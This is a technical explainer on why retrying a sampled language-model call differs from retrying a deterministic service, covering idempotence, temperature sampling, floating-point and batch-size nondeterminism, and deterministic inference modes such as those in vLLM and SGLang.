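# Why resampling a stochastic language model differs from retrying a deterministic service

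## What a retry assumes and what a language model call does

A retry is a request that a program sends again after an error, a timeout or a rejected result. Programmers rely on retries because many network and server faults pass within seconds, and because they expect the second request to run the same computation as the first. Large language models do not fit that expectation well because they generate text by sampling from a probability distribution, one fragment at a time, so a repeated request usually returns different text. In an agent, a system that uses a model's output to choose its next action, different text may lead to a different action.

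Suppose a banking app requests an account balance from a server and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The app retries and shows 240 dollars. The lost reply would have given the same figure unless a deposit arrived in between, in which case the newer figure is a better answer to the same question. Now suppose a customer-support agent sends a model the history of a refund dispute and asks for the next action, and the connection drops again. The lost reply was an instruction to look up the order, and the retry returns an instruction to escalate the case to a human. Either is a reasonable next step, but a network fault has changed the course of the customer's case, and the agent's own records don't show that the model first produced a different action.

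### Why services retry

Leach explains in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a post on the blog of the payments company Stripe, that outages, routing problems and other intermittent failures happen at some background rate in any network that carries enough traffic. Engineers call these failures transient, meaning that they go away without anyone repairing the program that ran into them. The client, the program that sends the request, can wait briefly and try again. Leach recommends a wait that grows in proportion to 2ⁿ after n failures, with some random "jitter" added so that clients that failed together do not all retry together and overload the server again. The jitter randomizes only the timing, and the client sends the same request each time.

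Retrying is only safe if the first attempt did not already do the work, and often the client cannot tell whether it did. Leach lists three points at which a call can fail. The connection may fail before the server receives anything, the server may stop partway through the operation, or the server may finish and the connection break before the reply gets back. The client can tell when it has failed to connect at all. If the connection breaks later, the client cannot distinguish a lost request from a lost reply, because it receives no response in either case. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns developers that restoring the connection does not settle whether the original request succeeded.

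At this point, the client may leave the work undone if it gives up or do it twice if it repeats the request. According to Amazon's cloud guide *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, performing an action at most once (send one request and stop) or at least once (keep sending until a confirmation arrives) is relatively simple, but performing it exactly once is harder. Agents face the same ambiguity when they make tool calls, which are requests to outside systems such as a payment service or a mail server. Xu (2026) writes in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* that when a tool call is interrupted, retrying risks duplicating the action, and assuming success may conceal that it never occurred. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) adds that agents don't have the usual remedies for this ambiguity by default.

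The main remedy is idempotence. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for web requests, defines a request method as idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. Replacing a stored address with a new one and deleting a file are both idempotent. Charging a card is not, unless the client attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeat. The standard advises against automatically retrying a non-idempotent request unless the client can establish that a repeat would be harmless or that the first request never took effect.

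This definition covers a request's effects on the server but does not require identical replies. Fielding notes that a repeated request has the same intended effect "though the response might differ". Determinism is a separate property, which a computation has if the same inputs always give the same output. An instruction to add ten dollars to an account is deterministic, since the same starting balance always gives the same new balance, but it is not idempotent, since running it twice adds twenty. A request for a random number is idempotent but not deterministic. Repeating it is harmless because the user has not asked it to change anything, but each reply may be different.

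A model call that only generates text is in the same category as the random number. The server may log every request, but Fielding's definition excludes such side effects because the user did not ask for them. The call is therefore safe to repeat in the sense that a retry won't duplicate any effect the user asked for, but this doesn't guarantee that the retry will return the same action.

### How a model call produces an output

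*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, traces the variation to a short sequence of steps. The application first assembles a context from its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results the task requires. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then scores every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, giving higher scores to tokens that are more likely to continue the context.

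A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one. T is the temperature, the setting that controls how widely the model samples among possible next tokens. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores, which concentrates probability on the leading token. A high one shrinks the gaps and spreads the probability out.

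A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the arithmetic. Each token stands for a whole action by the support agent, and the tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | Weight at T = 1 | Probability at T = 1 | Weight at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 54.60 | 0.867 |
| Escalate the case | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 7.39 | 0.117 |
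| Ask a question | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 1.00 | 0.016 |

The decoder, the part of the software that picks tokens, then gets a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its internal state. The decoder lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. At temperature 1, looking up the order occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.665 and escalating the case runs from there to 0.910, so the number 0.80 selects escalation. At temperature 0.5, the lookup's stretch extends to 0.867, so the same number selects the lookup.

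Each output a model generates for a given input is one draw, and resampling means taking another. In this small example, two independent draws disagree 49% of the time at temperature 1, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that to 23%.

The chosen token is added to the context, the model scores the vocabulary again, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete. An output may take hundreds of these choices. If two draws had a 99% chance of agreeing at each token, they would match over 200 tokens only about 13% of the time. After the first disagreement the contexts differ, so the model is scoring continuations of two different texts. Much of this variation is harmless rewording. Hydari and Iqbal ask readers to distinguish differences in wording from differences in action, since only the latter change what an agent does.

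The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of exactly zero, so software that accepts that value usually switches to greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring token each time and uses no random number. The output of hosted models can still vary at temperature zero because of how servers carry out the arithmetic. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a paper on tracing the causes of agent failures, current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting at all.

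### From output to action

Prakash (2026) observes in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* that most agents, from coding agents such as Claude Code to personal assistants, run the same loop around the model. In Hydari and Iqbal's account, the loop starts from a state, which covers the user's goal, the conversation, any stored or retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The application turns part of that state into a context, from which the model generates an output. A parser reads the output as an action, such as a call to an order database, which returns an observation. The application adds the output, action and observation to the state, builds a new context from it, and calls the model again. The full sequence of outputs, actions and observations in one run is the agent's trajectory.

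Inside this loop, a difference of a few tokens can lead to larger differences later. A data agent may write a database query that selects customers whose status is "active", or one that also selects those whose status is "pending". The two queries return different tables, and every later step works from the table returned. In the refund dispute, a lookup might reveal that the parcel arrived three weeks late, and that fact would then be in the context when the model produced its next action. If the model escalates the case instead, it goes into a human's queue, and the delivery date may never enter the context.

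Some of the variation in a trajectory comes from changes in the world rather than from sampling. An observation depends on the state of the world as well as on the action, so even if the model's output is fixed, the same lookup an hour later may return a different web page or stock level. Hydari and Iqbal therefore argue that any claim that an agent is reproducible has to cover the whole trajectory, not just the model call.

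### Four operations that go by the name of retry

Well before agents, *Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016), an expired draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, sorted repeated requests by who repeats them: a user who presses "reload", client software that resends a request on its own, or a network protocol or attacker that transmits the same packets again. The draft focused mainly on duplicate requests and how an application might detect them. For a model call, what stays the same between attempts matters more, and "retry" covers four operations.

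The simplest is to fetch a stored result. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a service that saves the status code and body of the first request made under each idempotency key and returns them to every later request with that key, even if the saved result was a server error. AWS describes the same behaviour, adding that the response stays identical even if the underlying data has since changed. Durable execution, the programming model that Prakash recommends for agents that work for days or weeks, extends the idea to a whole program. The runtime records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash the program runs again, but it takes the results of completed steps from the record instead of repeating them. A stored model output comes back word for word because the model does not run again. This works only if the output is stored before a failure can lose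 it. In the refund dispute, the first reply was lost in transit, so there is nothing to fetch unless the model's provider kept a copy.

A program can instead execute the same computation again. For an ordinary deterministic function, this requires only the same arguments. A model call depends on the visible request and also on inputs such as the model's weights, the tokenizer, the decoding software, the numerical conditions on the machine and the state of the random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal show that sampling repeats exactly if all of these match. Two copies of a model with the same context compute the same probabilities, and two generators in the same state produce the same number, so both copies pick the same token. Their contexts and generator states then still match, so every later token is the same too. The tutorial includes a script that tests this on two copies of GPT-2,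 a small older model.

*Causal Agent Replay* likewise reports that a model replays exactly when it runs locally, handles one request at a time and uses a fixed seed (the number that sets the random number generator's starting state). The caller controls much less on a hosted service. Some providers accept a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these providers may describe reproducibility as best-effort because the underlying system can change. Exact re-execution also reproduces bad outputs, which helps someone investigating a failure but not a program that needs a better answer.

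When a program resends a request to a hosted model with sampling switched on, the model usually draws again from the same context. If nothing in the service has changed, the probabilities are also the same, and only the random numbers are new. In the three-token example, an agent that has just lost a reply therefore still has a 24.5% chance of escalating the case at temperature 1, whatever the lost reply contained. A stored copy, an exact re-execution and a new draw can all answer a request that is identical byte for byte, so someone reading the client's code may be unable to tell from the retry instruction which of these the program will get.

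The remaining operation does change the request. When a parser rejects an output because, for example, the order number is missing, the program can append the rejected output y and an error message e to the original context c and ask again. The model then continues the text c + y + e. Every score may change, including those unrelated to the fault. The model may supply the missing order number, or it may drop the lookup and propose escalation. The error message can also stay in the conversation history and affect later steps. This kind of retry may well be more useful than a plain new draw, since the context now contains information about what went wrong. But its success rate may differ from that of a fresh attempt at the original request, and a log that records both as "retry" doesn't show which one occurred.

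### Earlier cases of repetition without sameness

Retries that work because something has changed predate language models. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied failures at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, and conjectured that most faults in production software are "soft", meaning that the failed operation usually works if the program returns to a clean state and tries again. Gray reasoned that testing has already removed most of the bugs that occur every time, leaving rare cases such as a full counter, a lost interrupt or a collision between two processes. Retrying gets past these because the environment is slightly different the second time. Gray called the soft faults Heisenbugs, because they tend to vanish under observation, and the repeatable ones Bohrbugs.

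Gray examined the error logs of the spooler, a system component, on several dozen machines. Whenever a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process retried the operation. Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the partner failed too, which happened in only one of 132 cases. This result covers one component of one company's well-tested product. Gray also cites a study of another operating system, whose recovery routines kept the system running in 76% of cases. Retries should succeed less often in younger or less tested software, since a bug that depends only on the input will recur every time.

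Gray's report, which compares ways of pairing a process with a backup, describes operations similar to three of those above. In one design, the backup used sequence numbers to spot a duplicate request and send the earlier reply again, which amounts to fetching a stored result. In another, two processors executed the same instructions in lockstep. This protected against broken hardware, but a programming bug made both copies fail in the same way, just as an exact re-execution of a model call would repeat a bad output. A retry succeeded after a Heisenbug because the two attempts were not quite the same, and a new draw works for the same reason. However, Gray assumed that modules either function correctly or detect the fault and stop, so variation between attempts affected only whether the work got done. In a model call, it can also change what work gets done, and a wrong output does not necessarily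 stop the process.

*MapReduce*, Dean and Ghemawat's 2004 paper on Google's system for processing large data sets on clusters of ordinary machines, shows the consequences of repeating a step whose result varies. Programmers supplied a map function, which turns input records into key-value pairs, and a reduce function, which combines the values that share a key. Machines in these clusters fail often, and the system handled failures chiefly by re-executing the tasks those machines had been running. Dean and Ghemawat promised the same output as a single fault-free run if the functions were deterministic, and "weaker but still reasonable semantics" if they were not.

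The weakness arises because a finished map task M leaves its output on the local disk of the machine that ran it. Suppose one reduce task, R1, reads its share of that output and the machine then fails. The system runs M again elsewhere, and a second reduce task, R2, reads its share from the new execution. The system ensures that the final file for each reduce task holds the data of only one execution, so R1's result and R2's result could each have come from a fault-free run of the program, but not necessarily the same run.

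If M used a sampled language model to label customer messages, it could label an ambiguous message a complaint in one execution and a question in the next. If R1 counted complaints from the first execution and R2 counted questions from the second, both would count that message. If the labels were reversed, neither would. Dean and Ghemawat could accept such cases because the vast majority of the functions in use at Google were deterministic. An agent, however, calls a sampled model at nearly every step. It can produce the same kind of inconsistency if one step has already acted on a first sample, a crash forces a second, and the remaining steps follow the second.

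## Why the same prompt gives different output at temperature zero

Hosted models often produce different text from the same prompt at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding uses no random numbers and should give the same result every time if the weights and prompt are fixed. Anthropic warns on the reference page for its temperature setting that results will not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature other than 1.0, so their users cannot request greedy decoding.

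A token's score shifts slightly with the number of other requests the server is processing, because of how the server does the arithmetic. When two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one ranks first.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The hardware has to round any sum that needs more digits than the format holds. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the researcher Horace He, gives an extreme example:

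(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Python's standard floating-point format keeps about 16 significant digits, and near 1e20 the numbers it can represent are 16,384 apart. In the first line, adding 0.1 to 1e20 gives 1e20 again after rounding, so the subtraction gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). The post also includes a program that sums the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. It produces 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

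Language models do a lot of this kind of adding. To score a single token, a model typically multiplies each of several hundred or several thousand internal numbers by a learned weight and adds up the products. The earlier layers consist largely of similar sums. Models also tend to run in 16-bit formats, which save memory and time but keep far fewer digits than Python does. A common one, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits, or two to three decimal digits.

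### Why the order depends on other people's requests

People often attribute the variation to the timing of threads on a graphics processor (GPU). In this account, the GPU runs thousands of threads at once and adds their partial results as they finish, in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that thread scheduling determines the order of addition. Some GPU routines do work this way, using an "atomic add" that lets each core add its share to a running total as soon as it is ready.

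Thinking Machines points out that a model usually generates text without using atomic adds. The post includes a test that multiplies the same two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU in bfloat16, and the results are bit-for-bit identical every time. The GPU runs many threads and rounds many sums during the test, so concurrency and rounding are not enough to explain the variation.

A second test changes the batch, the group of inputs that the GPU processes together. It multiplies one row of numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the first row's result, but the two versions differ by as much as 1,669.25. The inputs exaggerate the difference because they range from −1,000 to 1,000 and produce partial sums of around a billion that mostly cancel. Each version still produces the same result every time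 the script runs.

The difference arises from how kernels, the GPU's routines for operations such as matrix multiplication, divide up the work. Suppose each request in a batch requires a sum of 100 products. A large batch has enough requests to keep every core busy, so the kernel can give each sum to one core, which adds the products in sequence. A small batch would leave many cores idle this way, so it may be faster for five cores to add 20 products each and then combine the subtotals. Both procedures are fixed and correct, but they round at different points. Kernels may also use different hardware instructions for small batches, which can add numbers in a different order.

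Servers batch requests from different users because a GPU is inefficient when it handles one at a time, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The kernels lack batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result can depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines describes the server as deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. But a single user controls only one of those requests, and sees the effect of the others as unexplained variation. Engineers can write batch-invariant kernels, but these run somewhat slower.

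Later experiments with small open models support this diagnosis. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) ran Qwen3-0.6B with greedy decoding, one request at a time. When they reran 60 of the prompts, none of the outputs changed. When they processed prompts in batches of four, 104 of 150 outputs differed from the single-request version within 128 tokens.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, also found no changes when they reran requests alone. In their tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the software used the same order of addition for all three. Input length mattered too. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. At 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. A developer testing only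 at that length could wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same output for the same prompt.

### From a rounding difference to a different token

Most of these differences don't affect the text, because the leading token is usually well ahead of the next one. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Khan and R note that bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a score slightly above 20 rounds to either 20 or 20.125. Suppose the support agent from the refund dispute is choosing between two actions, each represented by one token, and two batch sizes produce the following sums.

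| Token | Sum, small batch | Stored score | Sum, large batch | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 20.065 | 20.125 | 20.060 | 20.000 |
| Escalate the case | 20.060 | 20.000 | 20.065 | 20.125 |

Each sum moves by only 0.005 but crosses 20.0625, the midpoint where rounding switches from down to up, so the stored scores move by 0.125 in opposite directions. Greedy decoding therefore selects the order lookup when the server is quiet and the escalation when it is busy. If both sums had rounded to the same number, the choice would have depended on the software's tie-breaking rule.

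Exact ties are a common place for outputs to split. Khan and R compared their single-request runs with three other ways of doing the same computation: batching, padding the prompt to a standard length, and checking several guessed tokens in one pass. Of the 296 points where an output first diverged, 39.2% were exact ties in the single-request run, compared with 1.5% of all positions. The gap was at most 0.375 at these points, while the median over all positions was 3.12.

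In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared batched runs of five larger open models with a fixed reference run and found that the chosen token changed at 0.3–1.3% of steps. In four of the models, the two competing tokens were always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, almost a quarter of the changes fell outside the top three. Chu and colleagues also tracked the internal values that each model had stored for the request. These deviated slightly from the reference throughout, but the deviation did not grow as the text got longer. It jumped when a token changed, by a factor of about 40 in one model. The rounding error therefore seems to be present at roughly the same level all along and to change the output when two tokens are nearly tied, rather than building up until it forces a change.

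In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when the same prompt is rerun. They ran ten exam-style questions through four models on four types of processor, 50 times per configuration, in batches filled with other randomly chosen questions. They compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, stopping once any run produced a different token. For about 90% of these candidates, the probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, while for roughly 1% the variation reached 5%. The large shifts occurred among tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Results were similar across models and processors.

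The raw scores, by contrast, moved by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. The softmax function accounts for the difference. If only two tokens are in contention and the gap between their scores is g, the leading token's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

If g grows by 0.125, a probability of 0.500 rises to 0.531, but a probability of 0.990 rises only to 0.991.

These shifts also affect sampling at higher temperatures, even with a fixed seed. In the earlier three-token example, looking up the order occupied the range from 0 to 0.665. If a different batch size moves the upper boundary to 0.670, the random number 0.667 selects the lookup instead of escalation.

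### One prompt, 1,000 completions

To measure the effect on whole outputs, Thinking Machines used Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to generate 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, each 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two completions picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 completions were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included the date of Feynman's birth. At the 103rd token, 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but the two groups then had different contexts, and either could split again at its next near-tie. Since only 8 completions diverged from the rest here, most of the 80 versions must have come from later splits. When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000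 completions were identical. This is the best evidence for its diagnosis, because removing the suspected cause also removed the variation.

As with sampled draws, a small risk at each token adds up over a long output. If each token has a probability q of changing, independently of the others, the probability that an output of n tokens contains no change is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ exp(−qn)

Suppose q is 0.0001, or one token in 10,000. By the formula, only about 37% of 10,000-token outputs would be unchanged (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Chu and colleagues measured much higher rates. At 0.3%, the bottom of their range, only about 5% of 1,000-token outputs would be unchanged. In Khan and R's batching result, 46 of 150 outputs stayed the same for up to 128 tokens, which implies a rate of about 0.9% per token, within Chu and colleagues' range.

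The assumption of independence is only a convenience, though. Near-ties occur at particular places in a text, and repeated runs of the same prompt reach the same near-ties until they diverge. In the Feynman test, an independent risk of 0.3% per token would have made about a quarter of the runs diverge within the first 102 tokens, but none did. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how any one prompt will behave.

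A retry at temperature zero therefore falls between re-execution and a new draw. If the support agent's model scored one action far above the rest, a retry will very probably return that action again, even if it is wrong. If two actions scored nearly the same, the retry may return the other. Unless the service reports token probabilities, the program can't determine which case applies. Developers therefore can't rely on repeated retries at temperature zero to give a better answer or to give the same one.

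### Precision, processors and batch size

Batch size is one of several conditions that change the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems with greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 configurations, one for each combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They also compared three number formats. Bfloat16 (BF16) stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23.

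The effects were largest in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The table gives its standard deviations across the 12 configurations on two mathematics benchmarks.

| Format | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Length in tokens, AIME'24 | Length in tokens, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 | 2,774 |
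| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 | 2,090 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 | 139 |

The 9-point standard deviation on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the benchmark has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, more than 90% of the model's BF16 responses diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% in FP32, but overall accuracy varied by only about a point.

Reasoning models are more likely to give different outputs for the same prompt, partly because their outputs are longer. Yuan and colleagues allowed them up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for other models. At an illustrative 0.0001 risk of a change at each token, 81% of outputs would reach the shorter limit unchanged, but only 4% would reach the longer one unchanged. They also found that reasoning models often gave the top two candidates for the next token almost equal probabilities.

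Extra digits also meant fewer changes to individual tokens when Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty switched one small model from single requests to batches of 32. Over 32,640 steps, 320 tokens changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest shifts they measured were exactly eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, as expected, since BF16 has three fewer binary digits of precision.

Researchers disagree about which batch sizes cause more variation. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in token probabilities with small batches, and Fu and colleagues saw more with large ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical size of the disturbance changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. These studies made different comparisons. Yuan's team compared results across GPU counts at each batch size, Fu's compared repeated runs of a question batched with others, and Nagisettygari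 and Sindiramutty compared a batched request with the same request run alone. None of these studies alone is a sound basis for choosing a batch size for its stability.

Fu's results also suggest that something besides the number of requests matters, since probabilities varied between runs with the same nominal batch size. The other questions in each batch probably differed in length, which would change how the server divided the work. This fits the requirement in the Thinking Machines post that results should not depend on how many requests the server processes together or how it slices each one.

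### Other inputs the caller does not see

Two servers that run the same model may use different number formats. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, note that one may use BF16 and the other FP16 because of a software default or an operator's choice. They found that 49–100% of greedy outputs on identical hardware differed between the two formats, depending on the model and task. Standard settings for deterministic execution made runs repeat exactly within each format but did not make the two formats agree.

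These differences affected results more on some tasks than on others. With Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of answers to a set of school mathematics problems switched between right and wrong. When the same model wrote short programs, only 26% of the texts were identical across formats, but 97.6% of the pass or fail results were the same.

Earlier requests to the server can also affect the output. Servers store the internal values they compute for a prompt, and many reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. This saves a lot of computation for agents, which resend their growing history at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse with greedy decoding and one request at a time, so batching with other users' requests could not affect the results. With reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, across ten combinations of model,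 number format and server software. With reuse on, the output changed at some point in 36–91% of agent episodes, depending on the combination. When the experimenters restored the stored values to their earlier state, these runs also repeated exactly, which shows that the output depended on what the server had processed before the request.

Near-ties can also occur in the mixture-of-experts design that many large models use. In this design, a router scores specialised subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one run and to experts 2 and 8 in another because of small numerical differences. This can happen at any layer and for any token. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) also notes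 that an ordinary floating-point system may choose different experts on different runs or machines when scores are nearly tied.

In some mixture-of-experts models, a request's output depends more directly on other users' requests. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) explains that when each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, tokens from different requests compete for places. The model is then deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single request within it. This would be true even with exact arithmetic, because the content of one user's request could displace another user's token. The Feynman test used a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-235B, but this competition was evidently not a factor, since changing the kernels was enough to make every completion the same.

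Providers also change the models behind their services. Cohere, for example, lets callers set a seed but warns that "under-the-hood updates to the model may invalidate the seed". A new version has different weights, so any of its scores can differ from the old version's by much more than a rounding error.

Finally, the full prompt may have changed between calls. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the retrieved documents, stored memory, policies or available tools in the context can change while the user's message stays the same. In the refund dispute, someone may have edited the refund policy between the two calls, or the application may insert the current time into its instructions. A developer investigating different results at temperature zero should compare the two complete contexts before suspecting the arithmetic, because a changed context is easier to detect and can change the output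 even when the top scores were not nearly tied.

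## Making inference repeatable, and what it costs

Developers who run a model on their own servers can make it return the same output for the same prompt, though this usually slows the model down. They can fix the order of addition or check each output against a fixed computation, and either method can guarantee identical text on a given machine. More precise numbers and extra training make differences rarer but don't rule them out. Customers of hosted models can't change the servers, so they depend on the settings the provider offers.

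### Kernels with a fixed order of addition

Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in its model that involve long sums.

Normalisation rescales a row of numbers to keep their typical size stable from layer to layer. In a common version called RMSNorm, each number xᵢ becomes

wᵢxᵢ / √(mean of x²)

where wᵢ is a learned weight and the mean runs over the row. The batch-invariant kernel gives each row to one core, which computes the whole sum. If there are more rows than cores, each core handles several rows in turn. If there are fewer rows than cores, some cores sit idle, because the kernel never splits a row between cores.

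For matrix multiplication, a GPU divides the result into rectangular tiles and assigns them to cores. Ordinary libraries choose among many kernels depending on matrix size, but Thinking Machines uses one configuration for every size. A 1,024 by 1,024 result contains 64 tiles of 128 by 128, so only 64 cores can work on it, even on a GPU with more than 100. Thinking Machines puts the performance loss at about 20% compared with Nvidia's standard library. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a 63% loss with the same kernels on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the larger loss to the lack of splitting and to newer hardware features that the kernels don't use.

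Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder to fix. When a model generates one token at a time, the sum over the earlier tokens may be the only work large enough to divide among the cores, so the kernel has to split that sum. An ordinary kernel splits it into as many pieces as are needed to fill the GPU, for example four pieces of 250 for a context of 1,000 tokens. The batch-invariant kernel uses a constant piece size instead. With a size of 256, it always divides those 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

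The server must also divide long prompts consistently. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at once. By default, the server processes the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so where it cuts the second prompt depends on the length of the first. The deterministic version moves the cut back to 2,048 tokens, a multiple of its fixed piece size.

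### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Thinking Machines demonstrated its kernels in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Generating 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds in the default mode, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. SGLang, another such program, then adopted the approach. In LMSYS's tests, SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer on average than its ordinary mode with two of the three attention kernels available, and 45–55% longer with the third. Over 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one distinct output per prompt in every test.

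The delay can be much larger on a busy server, because slower processing makes requests queue. At 12 requests per second, Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests per second, it rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds.

Both programs have since extended their deterministic modes. LMSYS supported only dense models in 2025, but SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes a mixture-of-experts example. FlashInfer, one of SGLang's three most common attention kernels, still can't reuse the stored values of earlier prompts in this mode, which makes it inefficient for agents. An earlier release of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs. The vLLM documentation from November 2026 adds older Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. It lists large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b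 as tested, but still describes the feature as a beta.

In outside tests of the initial vLLM version, Yang, In and Zhang (2025, *Batch-invariance*) found that none of the several small models they tried was batch-invariant. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a later vLLM test that failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 GPU, even with the batch-invariant mode on, but passed on other hardware. The test compared ordinary greedy decoding with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together. Developers who need exact repeats should test the mode with their own model and hardware. They should also expect results to change when they replace the GPU or the numerical library, because batch invariance fixes the order of addition only within one setup.

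### Checking tokens after generating them

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need repeatable output. LLM-42, a system Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, instead generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them only for requests that need repeatable output.

Suppose the system has confirmed token A, and the fast kernels then generate B, C and D. The checker feeds A, B, C and D to the same model in a single pass and computes which token should follow each one. If it gets B, C, D and E, the system accepts B, C and D and adds E. If it gets B and then X, the system keeps B, replaces C with X, discards D and continues from X. Each check therefore confirms at least one new token.

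The check is repeatable because it always processes the same number of tokens, with padding if the output ends early. Most GPU kernels add numbers in the same order for all inputs of a given size, so LLM-42 can keep most existing kernels. It also replaces the model's stored internal values with those from the check. Otherwise, rounding differences from the fast pass could affect later tokens even if every token so far had matched.

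Checking only a few tokens at a time uses the GPU inefficiently, but a mismatch in a larger check forces the system to redo more tokens. The system regenerated 6.8% of tokens with 32 tokens per check and 46.4% with 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together.

They measured the total speed of a server when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output.

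| Method | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation, no guarantee | 931 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 415 |
| LLM-42 | 911 |

LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other, even when every request needed repeatable output. These tests used a single 8-billion-parameter model. LLM-42 also withholds tokens until it has checked them, so text reaches the user in bursts. When inference runs across several GPUs, operators must avoid communication methods that add numbers in an order that depends on a request's place in the batch.

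Chu and colleagues' system, MarginGate, saves work by checking only the steps where the top two scores are close. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that it still had to check 18.6% of steps to make Llama-3.1-8B's outputs fully repeatable.

### More precise numbers and wider gaps

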